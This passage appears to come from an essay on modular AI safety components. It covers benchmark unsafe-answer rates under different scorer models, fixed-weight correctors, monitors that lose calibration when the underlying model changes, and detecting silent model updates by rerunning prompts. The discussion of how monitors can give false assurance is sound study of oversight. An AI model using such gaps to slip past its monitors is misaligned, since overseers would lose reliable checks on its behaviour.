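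Components can also be replaced. On SORRY-Bench, Safety Game returned unsafe answers 41.5% of the time when Llama 3.2 1B scored the candidates, and 15.5% when Llama Guard scored their risk. But with Llama 2 7B's own scores the rate was 5.1%, so a specialized component is not always better, and the user has to test each combination. The advisers that worked on GPT-5 without retraining are further evidence that a component can remain useful after its original target model is replaced.

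A learned corrector is itself a language model, and output tests can't show how it would behave after further training. But its owner can keep its weights fixed, which a customer can't do with a provider's model. Even a fixed component may become unsuitable when the model it is used with changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that a monitor calibrated on an old model may raise false alarms or give false assurance on a new one, and recommends suspending the agent until the monitor has been recalibrated and tested.

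*Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets the user's standards. This works for named versions, but a user can detect a silent change only after it happens, by regularly rerunning the same prompts. Catching a change that affects 1% of requests takes about 300 random prompts, and the user must then distinguish it from random variation. For refusals, that variation can be small, since Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in only 6 of 703 paired trials.
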